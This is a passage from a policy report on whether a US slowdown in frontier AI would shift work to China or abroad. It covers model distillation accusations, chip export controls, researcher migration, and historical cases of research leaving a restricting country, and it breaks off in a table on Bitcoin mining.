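Much distillation happens openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover it.

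### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In June it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more over six weeks, as Euronext reported. The September figure for Moonshot comes from *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

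| Date of accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | more than 23 million |

Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, tips from other companies. Some of the Moonshot data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the newest model was worth the effort of switching, and a halt at the frontier would deprive it of newer ones.

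OpenAI has made similar complaints. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security, and later said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3.

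China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of the reply, notes that the ministry both denied the practice and defended it as common. The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. In talks that same month, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

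The flat denial isn't believable, even without Anthropic's account data, because Chinese researchers describe distilling American models in their own papers. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, though a model could also pick up that habit from chatbot text on the open web. The ministry is right that American companies distill rivals' models too. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used data from Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, which it could do legally because Kimi K2.5 has open weights.

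### How much does distillation transfer?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch has tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. One of its examples is DeepSeek's own experiment of training smaller models on R1's answers:

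| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (difficult science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the teacher's skill at mathematics but scored little better on the science questions than the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation can therefore transfer a narrow skill with very little compute, but broad knowledge needs a bigger model. Epoch tentatively estimates that, over a wide range of tasks, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A leading American lab has roughly ten times as much compute as a typical Chinese one, so if distillation saves a factor of three, the Chinese lab still has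 to make up another factor of 3.3 in other ways.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, thinks distillation matters less than that and is losing importance. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that developers mainly use it early in training, when a model learns from about a million worked examples how to approach a new kind of problem. A lab then has to improve the model through reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and that stage now accounts for much more of the final performance than it used to. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

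By that standard, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were a small experiment, but MiniMax's 13 million were substantial, even though one long task can take many exchanges. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, whereas about four billion are enough to distil R1.

Lambert also doubts the White House's story about Kimi K3. Fable 5 became public in June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, which left hardly any time to use Fable 5 in training K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does count one case of illicit distillation involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That case is compatible with Lambert's doubt, since distillation that came too late for K3 could still help its successor, and older Claude models could have helped K3.

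The most informative evidence comes from this autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards. A source told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

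These accounts are anonymous, and a lab that is behind schedule may welcome an outside excuse. Still, they suggest that Chinese labs lose significant time without the best teacher models, but not that they stop. Zhipu had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, a delay of weeks. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, with a new design that it says lets a model with 750 billion parameters perform like one with two to three trillion. Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta also shows that one American company can achieve little by withholding its models if its competitors keep selling theirs.

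### Do Chinese labs only follow?

Rival developers do not depend on American progress. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and scores each answer against other answers to the same question. According to mtslive, several Chinese techniques have become central to the design of American models. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

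The largest advances have mostly come from the United States, though. Google and OpenAI produced the transformer, the first reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how much a model will improve with more compute. Epoch thinks this is partly because research takes so much compute. AI companies use more of it on experiments than on training the models they release, and some ideas show their full value only at a large scale. Chinese labs have been very good at making a known kind of model cheaper, as one would expect from talented people who are short of chips.

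Arbel and Tokson draw a more worrying conclusion from o1. They think it shifted competition from raw compute towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate for themselves. If the next big advance depends more on a clever idea than on a huge cluster, a Chinese lab could well find it first, whether or not the US slows down.

### Chips

Chips are China's tightest constraint, and the United States has some control over China's access to them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, argues that Chinese labs have world-class talent but have stayed close to American labs only by getting around chip controls and distilling American models.

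Until recently, American export controls covered the sale of advanced chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not legally import. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia, according to Financial Times reporting that Anthropic cites. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, says Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to Kimi K3.

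A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts:

- Data centres outside the United States need a licence for advanced American chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. KIberblick gives the threshold as about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.
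- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand need a licence too, because of the risk that someone will divert them to China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt.
- Factories that make or package chips for designers without US approval have fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls.

The threshold is about a thousandth of what Epoch estimates smugglers had already brought into China. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the licence requirement has already led customers or providers to delay or cancel $12.58 billion of cloud business, as counted by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Moonshot, which rents its training compute abroad, expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access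 entirely. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

Smuggling will be harder to stop. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026).

Chinese chips can't yet make up the shortfall. Huawei's output is only a few percent of Nvidia's, and that share will halve in 2027, according to an analysis of company plans that Anthropic cites. The share could fall even without a drop in Huawei's output, because Nvidia is growing so fast. But China lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it can't make enough of the high-bandwidth memory those chips use.

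### Do the controls hold China back or make it self-reliant?

Anthropic argues that the controls work and should be tighter. It says that if the United States closed off smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Chinese executives give some support to the premise. One, at a large cloud company, called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap with the United States may actually be widening. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its forecast deserves some suspicion, but Moonshot's reported expectations also support it.

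The political scientist Jeffrey Ding attacked the paper in his newsletter. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions seven of its assumptions, of which three matter here:

- **The deadline.** In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper expects it in 2028. Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, found that they took decades to change economies and armies.
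- **The side effects.** Controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and push supply chains into a form that later controls can't reach. If AI takes ten years or more to matter, these costs could outweigh a temporary lead.
- **Separate national industries.** American and Chinese AI are tangled together. The American company Perplexity, for instance, offers its subscribers a Kimi model.

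Ding is right that the benefits of controls come before most of their drawbacks. His history is less useful for judging a slowdown, because it concerns how quickly people adopt a technology. A lab could lose control of a dangerous model long before most businesses had adopted it.

Chinese labs are showing signs of the self-reliance he warns about. Zhipu has switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Anthropic replies to this kind of argument that Beijing was already investing heavily in chips years before the controls, and that little evidence suggests it will catch up. But private labs had less reason to use inferior chips while they could still rent Nvidia's, so the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have had.

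Epoch thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is much less sure about what happens after that. The controls almost certainly make it harder for China to overtake the US during a slowdown of up to a year or two, but they might not during a ten-year halt, because that could give China enough time to build its own supply.

### How large is the dependence?

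Nobody has measured how much of China's AI progress comes from the United States. Chinese models have steadily lagged American ones by several months, which would happen if Chinese labs copied each American advance, but also if they did all their own research with a constant fraction of the American compute. Epoch leans towards the second explanation, and thinks the compute gap hasn't changed much. Only a slowdown by the leader would distinguish the two explanations, and no American slowdown has yet lasted long enough to do so.

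The evidence so far suggests that Chinese labs depend moderately on American progress. Distillation probably cuts the compute they need at some stages of training severalfold, and they learn from American releases which ideas are worth pursuing. But they do their own engineering, and they kept releasing models when access became harder.

This kind of dependence would do more to keep Chinese labs from overtaking American ones than to keep them from catching up. If American labs stopped training new models, Chinese labs could go on distilling the ones already on sale, and might close much of the gap at nearly their usual speed. After that, they would have no stronger model to distill and nobody ahead of them to show what works next, and they would have to do the research that needs the most computing power with far fewer chips. The more they rely on copying now, the more they would slow down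 at that point.

A US slowdown might slow Chinese labs less than this dependence suggests, for two reasons. First, Anthropic warns that Chinese labs also use American models as tools for their own AI research, and a model that is good enough at research could help a lab build a model better than itself. Second, the crackdown on distillation lengthens the American lead but forces Chinese labs to learn to manage without American models, and those that succeed would lose less if American progress slowed.

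## Would American labs, researchers and data centres move abroad?

Chinese labs would lose less from an American slowdown if people who know American methods moved to China. American labs might also continue their work in a third country. But a frontier lab needs staff, money, chips, electricity and a legal home, and some of these are slow to move. Money and model weights can cross a border in a day and a researcher in a few months, but replacing a large data centre usually takes a year or more.

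### Researchers

By one count, more top AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, examines people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) reports that Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. They found that 41% worked in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% in the United States, down from 46%.

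Most of that change comes from Chinese students who never left China, rather than from an exodus. The share of these researchers with a first degree from China rose from 46% to 57%, and more of them now stay there. By The Economist's own count, 68% of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree were still in China in 2025, compared with about a third in 2019. The United States kept 89% of its own talent, while Europe kept 60%.

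Counts of conference papers also overstate China's strength in AI research, because American labs publish so little and, as The Economist points out, Chinese academics often need papers for promotion. Google was the top workplace in the 2022 ranking, and Peking University is now at the top.

Following the same people over time gives a better idea of who moves. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up 100 Chinese-born researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. The researchers had plenty of reasons to leave during those years, including visa trouble, a pandemic and several failed espionage prosecutions.

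Ten people can still matter a great deal. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot after earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Younger researchers also seem more willing to return. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

Very few AI researchers move from the United States to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one person had moved the other way, despite a new Chinese visa for scientists and generous grants. The ratio apparently compares Chinese people in America with Americans in China, so it leaves out returnees like Yang.

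America's weakness is attracting new people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, excluding China. America's net inflow, as a 12-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The country still gained more people than it lost, and the net inflow in both years was tiny compared with the 220,520 authors and inventors already there.

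### Would they go if the labs slowed down?

No large survey seems to have put that question to researchers. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about moving in general:

- GovAI's *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* reports a 2019 survey of more than 500 people who publish at leading conferences. Nearly 60% of those outside the United States saw a better than one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. The figure was 35% for the United Kingdom, 28% for Canada and 10% for China.
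- CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed people with AI doctorates. Those working in the United States thought they were unlikely to leave, and 74% of the non-citizens planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship. Among those who had left, 60% called job opportunities abroad extremely relevant and 57% said the same of family obligations.
- A poll of about 1,600 readers of the journal *Nature* in March 2025 points the other way. More than 75% were considering leaving the United States, according to AAU's *Scientific Talent in America*.

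The *Nature* poll covered scientists of all kinds during large cuts to research funding. Respondents were self-selected, so angry scientists may have been overrepresented. Considering a move is also very different from making one, although applications from US-based scientists for jobs abroad did rise that winter, by 32% from a year earlier.

CSET's finding about jobs is the most useful for judging a slowdown. A delay of a few months would leave nearly everyone's job in place, and many researchers could spend the time on safety work or products. Some might welcome it, judging by the employees' statement on pacing. If the government stopped frontier training for years, the most ambitious researchers would lose the work they came for, and surveys from before such a halt can't show how many would move abroad to continue it. If only one company slowed down, its researchers wouldn't need to emigrate.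 They could join an American competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

### Visas and exit permits

In September 2025 President Trump made it more expensive to bring foreign researchers to the US by imposing a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. After 20 states sued, a judge struck down the fee in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused to revive it in July (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). The administration has since proposed a new fee of $103,265 through ordinary rule-making.

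A frontier lab can afford the fee for a researcher it really wants, but universities and small companies often can't. The fee would therefore mostly reduce the number of people who start a career in the United States. It doesn't push out the people already settled there, who are the ones who know how the frontier labs work.

China is trying to stop its own researchers from leaving. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* describes a rule for people on strategically important projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, who need official approval before they travel abroad. The Chinese government tightened the limits through the summer:

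- Investment rules that took effect on 1 July restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.
- On 15 September, Beijing introduced exit bans for citizens who it thinks endanger the country's industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported.
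- By late September the husbands, wives and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission too, even for short trips. This comes from Bloomberg's sources, by way of InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

These limits keep expertise in China, but they also make moving there riskier. A Chinese researcher in California who goes home to work at a leading lab may not be able to leave again, and their family may face the same restrictions.

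### What companies threatened, and what they did

Companies have warned several times that an AI law would drive them out, so their warnings can be checked.

The clearest American dispute over whether regulation would drive AI developers away concerned SB 1047, California's 2024 safety-testing bill. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that this argument made no sense, because the bill covered any company that did business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, so OpenAI's warning was never tested.

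A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, while Anthropic endorsed the bill. The law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all kept their headquarters in the state.

Technology companies sometimes leave California. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX would move its headquarters to Texas. He said the last straw was a state law on what schools tell parents about a child's gender identity. A few weeks later, he publicly supported SB 1047.

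The threats were more direct in Europe. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the draft EU AI Act and would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich.

American companies did delay or withhold some products in the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot there about two months after most of the world. Meta did not offer some of its image-capable Llama models to European users in 2024, and it brought its AI assistant to the EU only in March 2025. Much of this was because of privacy law rather than the AI Act. The companies gave up some European customers for a while but did not move any research.

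The record so far gives some reason to discount threats to leave, but it doesn't include a real slowdown. SB 53 and the parts of the AI Act that apply to frontier models mostly require documents, testing and reports. A law that stopped a company from training its next model would cost it far more, so it would have a much stronger reason to leave.

### Money and model weights

Investors would quickly move money abroad if they expected a long halt. Americans can easily invest in a British or Emirati lab, but investing in China is harder. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models above a computing threshold, which is 10^25 operations for most models. The rules exempt publicly traded shares, though, and both Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Beijing has also moved to limit American investment in its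 sensitive technology companies. Even with more money, Chinese labs couldn't buy many more chips while the export controls remain in place.

Weights are physically the easiest thing to move. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, but two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. A lab could thus send its best model to a foreign office more easily than the chips to run it. It would still need thousands of those chips to serve the model to many customers, and far more to train a successor.

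China treats weights more cautiously. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but companies would face more oversight if they transferred a model or installed it on foreign servers. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered for open release and licensing abroad.

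### Data centres

American companies already build data centres abroad, even without a US slowdown. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building. The Gulf offered cheap energy and ample state money, and the US government preferred the region to use American chips rather than Chinese ones. Two months later OpenAI announced a smaller project near Narvik in northern Norway, where hydropower is cheap and the climate helps with cooling.

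The chips come with conditions. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it hosts at home. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state company, provided both met strict security and reporting requirements. The published conditions are meant to keep chips and technology away from China, and they don't limit what anyone may train. But because the US government can refuse a licence, it could also make one conditional on a limit on training.

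A lab can use a foreign data centre without moving its staff. Engineers in San Francisco can run a training job in Abu Dhabi much as they would run one in Texas. This is probably the easiest form of relocation, and a US law that restricted training only on American soil would encourage it.

How much training could move abroad depends on the machines already there, most of which are presumably busy with other work. Even the fastest new site, probably xAI's first Memphis cluster, took 122 days to build in 2024, and xAI started with an empty factory and could buy chips without an export licence. A three-month pause would end before a company could do the same in another country.

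On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and went against the industry in nearly all of them. The results offer a partial test of whether construction moves abroad easily. If it does, some of the rejected projects should turn up in Canada, Norway or the Gulf, but a month is too short to tell. A developer rejected by one town will normally try the next county first, where it needs no export licence, so the votes are more likely to move data centres around the United States than out of it. Under a national limit, developers could not avoid the restriction by moving to another county.

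### How far US law reaches

Whether moving would help a company depends on what the law applies to.

US export controls apply to American chips wherever they are. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover many chips made in foreign factories with American technology. Nearly all the best AI chips are covered, including those that Nvidia designs in California and has made in Taiwan. A lab that moved to London or Abu Dhabi would still depend on the US government to allow the sale of chips for its next cluster.

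The United States has shown that it can regulate its citizens' technical work in another country. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to help China make advanced chips, even if they live in China. Some American employees of Chinese chipmakers stopped work within days, and the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The rule does not cover training AI models in general, and extending it to an American who works for a lab in Britain would be a big step that might need an act of Congress.

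Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. The exemption for published research leaves a large gap, because a company or researcher can generally post a method online for anyone to read.

An American lab could reincorporate abroad, but if its old shareholders kept at least 80% of the new company, the US would generally still tax it as an American company unless it did substantial business in the new country. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, would review a sale to foreign owners and could recommend that the president block it.

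A law can apply to all companies that sell in a market, wherever they are based. The EU AI Act works this way, and so would a US rule that required tests before release. A lab that moved abroad could escape the rule only by giving up its American customers.

| Form of slowdown | What a lab would have to move or give up to escape it |
|---|---|
| Local ban on data centres | The new building, perhaps only to the next county |
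| Limit on training on US soil | The training run, but not the staff |
| Limit on training by US companies anywhere | Its legal home and ownership, and perhaps its American staff |
| Conditions on export licences for chips | American chips and most others of similar quality |
| Tests before release in the United States | Its American customers |

A carefully written law could prevent most relocation by combining limits on companies with conditions on chips. Amodei's proposed speed limit applies to developers, so a company shouldn't be able to avoid it just by moving a training run to Norway.

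A determined government can keep control over an AI company that moves abroad, as China has shown. The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then bought it for about $2 billion. But Beijing still had power over founders, staff and technology that had come from China, and it made Meta undo the purchase.

### Allied countries or China?

Most American labs and researchers that left would probably go to allied countries. The United Kingdom is the most obvious choice. Among the countries listed above, it came second to the United States in the GovAI survey, and it had the second-largest net inflow of AI authors and inventors in Stanford's data for 2025. Google DeepMind and one of the strongest government institutes for testing AI are already there. Canada has many researchers too, but more left than arrived that year. The UAE has more to offer data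 centres than researchers. It had about 3,000 of these authors and inventors, a tenth of Canada's total.

Allied governments might not welcome a lab fleeing an American safety law, because they depend on the United States for chips and, in most cases, military protection. An ally that thought the slowdown was a mistake might still welcome one, particularly if it expected the next US president to reverse the policy.

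China would be a poor destination for an American company. The company would lose its legal supply of advanced chips and come under two governments' export rules, and its staff would face Chinese travel limits. The choice can look different to an individual, especially one born in China. The Economist found that about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China. Chinese companies recruit them actively, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all running booths at NeurIPS to find returnees. Sheehan told KrASIA that China had very few opportunities for frontier work five or ten years ago and has many now.

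A long American halt would make those offers more attractive, and a few dozen people with recent experience at OpenAI or Anthropic could save a Chinese lab many months of experiments. But they would be speeding up an industry that can already staff itself. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford which argues that China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained or worked abroad. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a foreign degree.

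## What happened when other research was restricted in one country?

No American AI lab has been through a long slowdown, so the best evidence about where the work would go comes from other activities that one country restricted while others did not. The share that moved abroad varied widely. European carbon pricing seems to have moved very little industry, while about 40% of the Bitcoin mining that China shut down had restarted abroad within about three months.

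### How to measure leakage

Suppose an activity falls by 100 units at home after a new rule and rises by 15 units abroad. If the rule caused the whole rise, the leakage rate is 15%. If the activity abroad would have grown by 10 units anyway, the rule caused only 5 of the 15, and the rate is 5%.

A good study therefore needs a similar case that the rule didn't affect, to show what would have happened without the rule. Leakage also tends to grow as people find ways to move, so the rate in the first three months doesn't reliably predict the rate in the fifth year.

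### Stem cells: a dip, then a recovery at home

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtain them by destroying embryos. An American group first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on the cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. States and private donors could still fund either kind of research. President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

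Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted how often later American and foreign papers cited 16 founding papers on stem cells. For comparison, they did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching genes off. American scientists had also pioneered RNAi in 1998, but nobody restricted it. If American follow-up work fell behind foreign work on stem cells but not on RNAi, the policy was probably the cause.

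American stem cell research fell to 35–40% below the expected level. In 2003, the worst year, it was 40% of foreign output after adjusting for the RNAi trend. By 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a difference. The top 25 universities recovered almost completely after 2003, helped by private money. Harvard's Stem Cell Institute, for example, had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006 and kept its embryonic work physically separate from anything with federal funding. Less wealthy institutions recovered only partly. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but not afterwards.

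This method can't produce a leakage rate, because it compares American output with foreign output. A fall in American output would look the same as a rise in foreign output.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect on American research. Both teams found a dip and a recovery, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years, so even a severe early dip barely shows in the total for the whole period.

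The figures for other countries say more about displacement:

| Authors' location | Share of embryonic stem cell papers | Share of RNAi papers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 25% |
| South Korea (permissive) | 5% | 2% |
| Israel (permissive) | 4% | 1% |
| China (permissive) | 6% | 13% |
| Japan (restrictive) | 4% | 10% |

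Permissive countries did gain ground, but mainly at the expense of countries such as Japan and Germany, whose laws or policies constrained the research itself. The American policy cut off one source of money, and scientists found others. Several states provided funding, including $250 million in 2007 alone, and California came to produce 30% of American publications. Much of the research that moved therefore stayed within the United States.

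Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people called stem cell research strategic because the United States was reluctant to pursue it. This is a good reason to expect that an American slowdown in AI would encourage investment elsewhere. But that investment may not produce results. China had permissive rules, yet its share of stem cell papers was less than half its share of RNAi papers.

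### Recombinant DNA: one famous trip to England

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria, until people understood the risks better. As far as anyone knows, scientists in all countries complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded. Britain wrote its own rules, and many other countries followed either the US or the British model.

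The American rules did send one well-known team abroad. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, but the experiment required the highest level of containment, which Harvard didn't have. In 1978 the group flew to England and worked for several weeks at Porton Down, a government laboratory that studied defences against biological weapons. The experiment failed because their samples were contaminated and they had copied the rat insulin gene from their earlier work instead of the human one.

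The group chose Porton Down because it met the required standard, not to escape regulation. Porton Down was more secure than the laboratory the experiment left, so in terms of the earlier arithmetic, the work was less dangerous abroad than it would have been at home.

The group's competitors avoided the rules without leaving California. Scientists at the start-up Genentech and the City of Hope research centre built the insulin gene chemically instead of copying it from human tissue. The rules didn't cover synthetic DNA, and this team produced human insulin first. AI rules could have the same weakness. A cap on training compute, for instance, would give labs a strong reason to look for ways to improve models with less compute.

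Nobody has calculated a leakage rate for recombinant DNA research. It was probably low, because a small research community had helped design the rules, other countries adopted similar ones, and the authorities began to relax them within a few years.

### Visas: up to nine jobs abroad for every ten refusals

The clearest measurement of research jobs moving abroad comes from limits on H-1B visas. The annual cap on new visas for private companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000 for the 2004 fiscal year. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) combines visa records with confidential government data on American multinationals to examine how those companies responded.

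She tested this in two ways. The first compared companies that had relied heavily on the visas with companies that hadn't. Before the cap fell, the two groups' foreign workforces grew at similar rates. Afterwards, the dependent companies increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than the others, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). The second test used years when there were too many applications and the government drew lots, so luck decided which companies went short of staff. This makes it unlikely that the companies were expanding abroad for other reasons.

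Multinationals hired an average of 0.4 people abroad for each visa refusal, and the most globalised companies hired 0.9. Most of the growth in hiring was in India and China, which had many skilled workers, and in Canada, which was close by and let companies bring in workers from other countries more easily. Microsoft opened a research office in Vancouver after complaining about American visa limits.

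These figures are a reasonable approximation of leakage rates, at 40% and 90%, but the true rates could be higher. A company that was refused a visa could hire an American instead, and then no job left the country. If 100 refusals led to 50 such hires and 40 jobs abroad, the number of jobs at home would have fallen by only 50, and leakage would be 80% rather than 40%. The figures also leave out people who were refused a visa and went to work for a different company abroad.

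Companies responded very differently. In a 2019 draft of the same study, Glennon found a statistically significant increase in foreign employment only among the companies that used the visas most, and a larger effect in companies that did a lot of research. Frontier AI labs also use these visas heavily and do a lot of research. The companies that moved the most work already had offices abroad, so they didn't have to set up a new organisation before hiring there.

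### Bitcoin mining: the machines left, and many came back

Bitcoin miners compete for new coins by running specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses. China had three-quarters of the world's mining power in 2019. In mid-2021 the government banned mining, citing financial stability and energy use.

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the world's total Bitcoin mining power fell by 38% in June 2021. It had almost fully recovered by late December. Between April and August, the US share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%, and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%.

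We can roughly estimate leakage using figures from *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022). The figures are in exahashes per second, or billions of billions of guesses per second, and those for the rest of the world are calculated from each country's reported amount and share.

| Month | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
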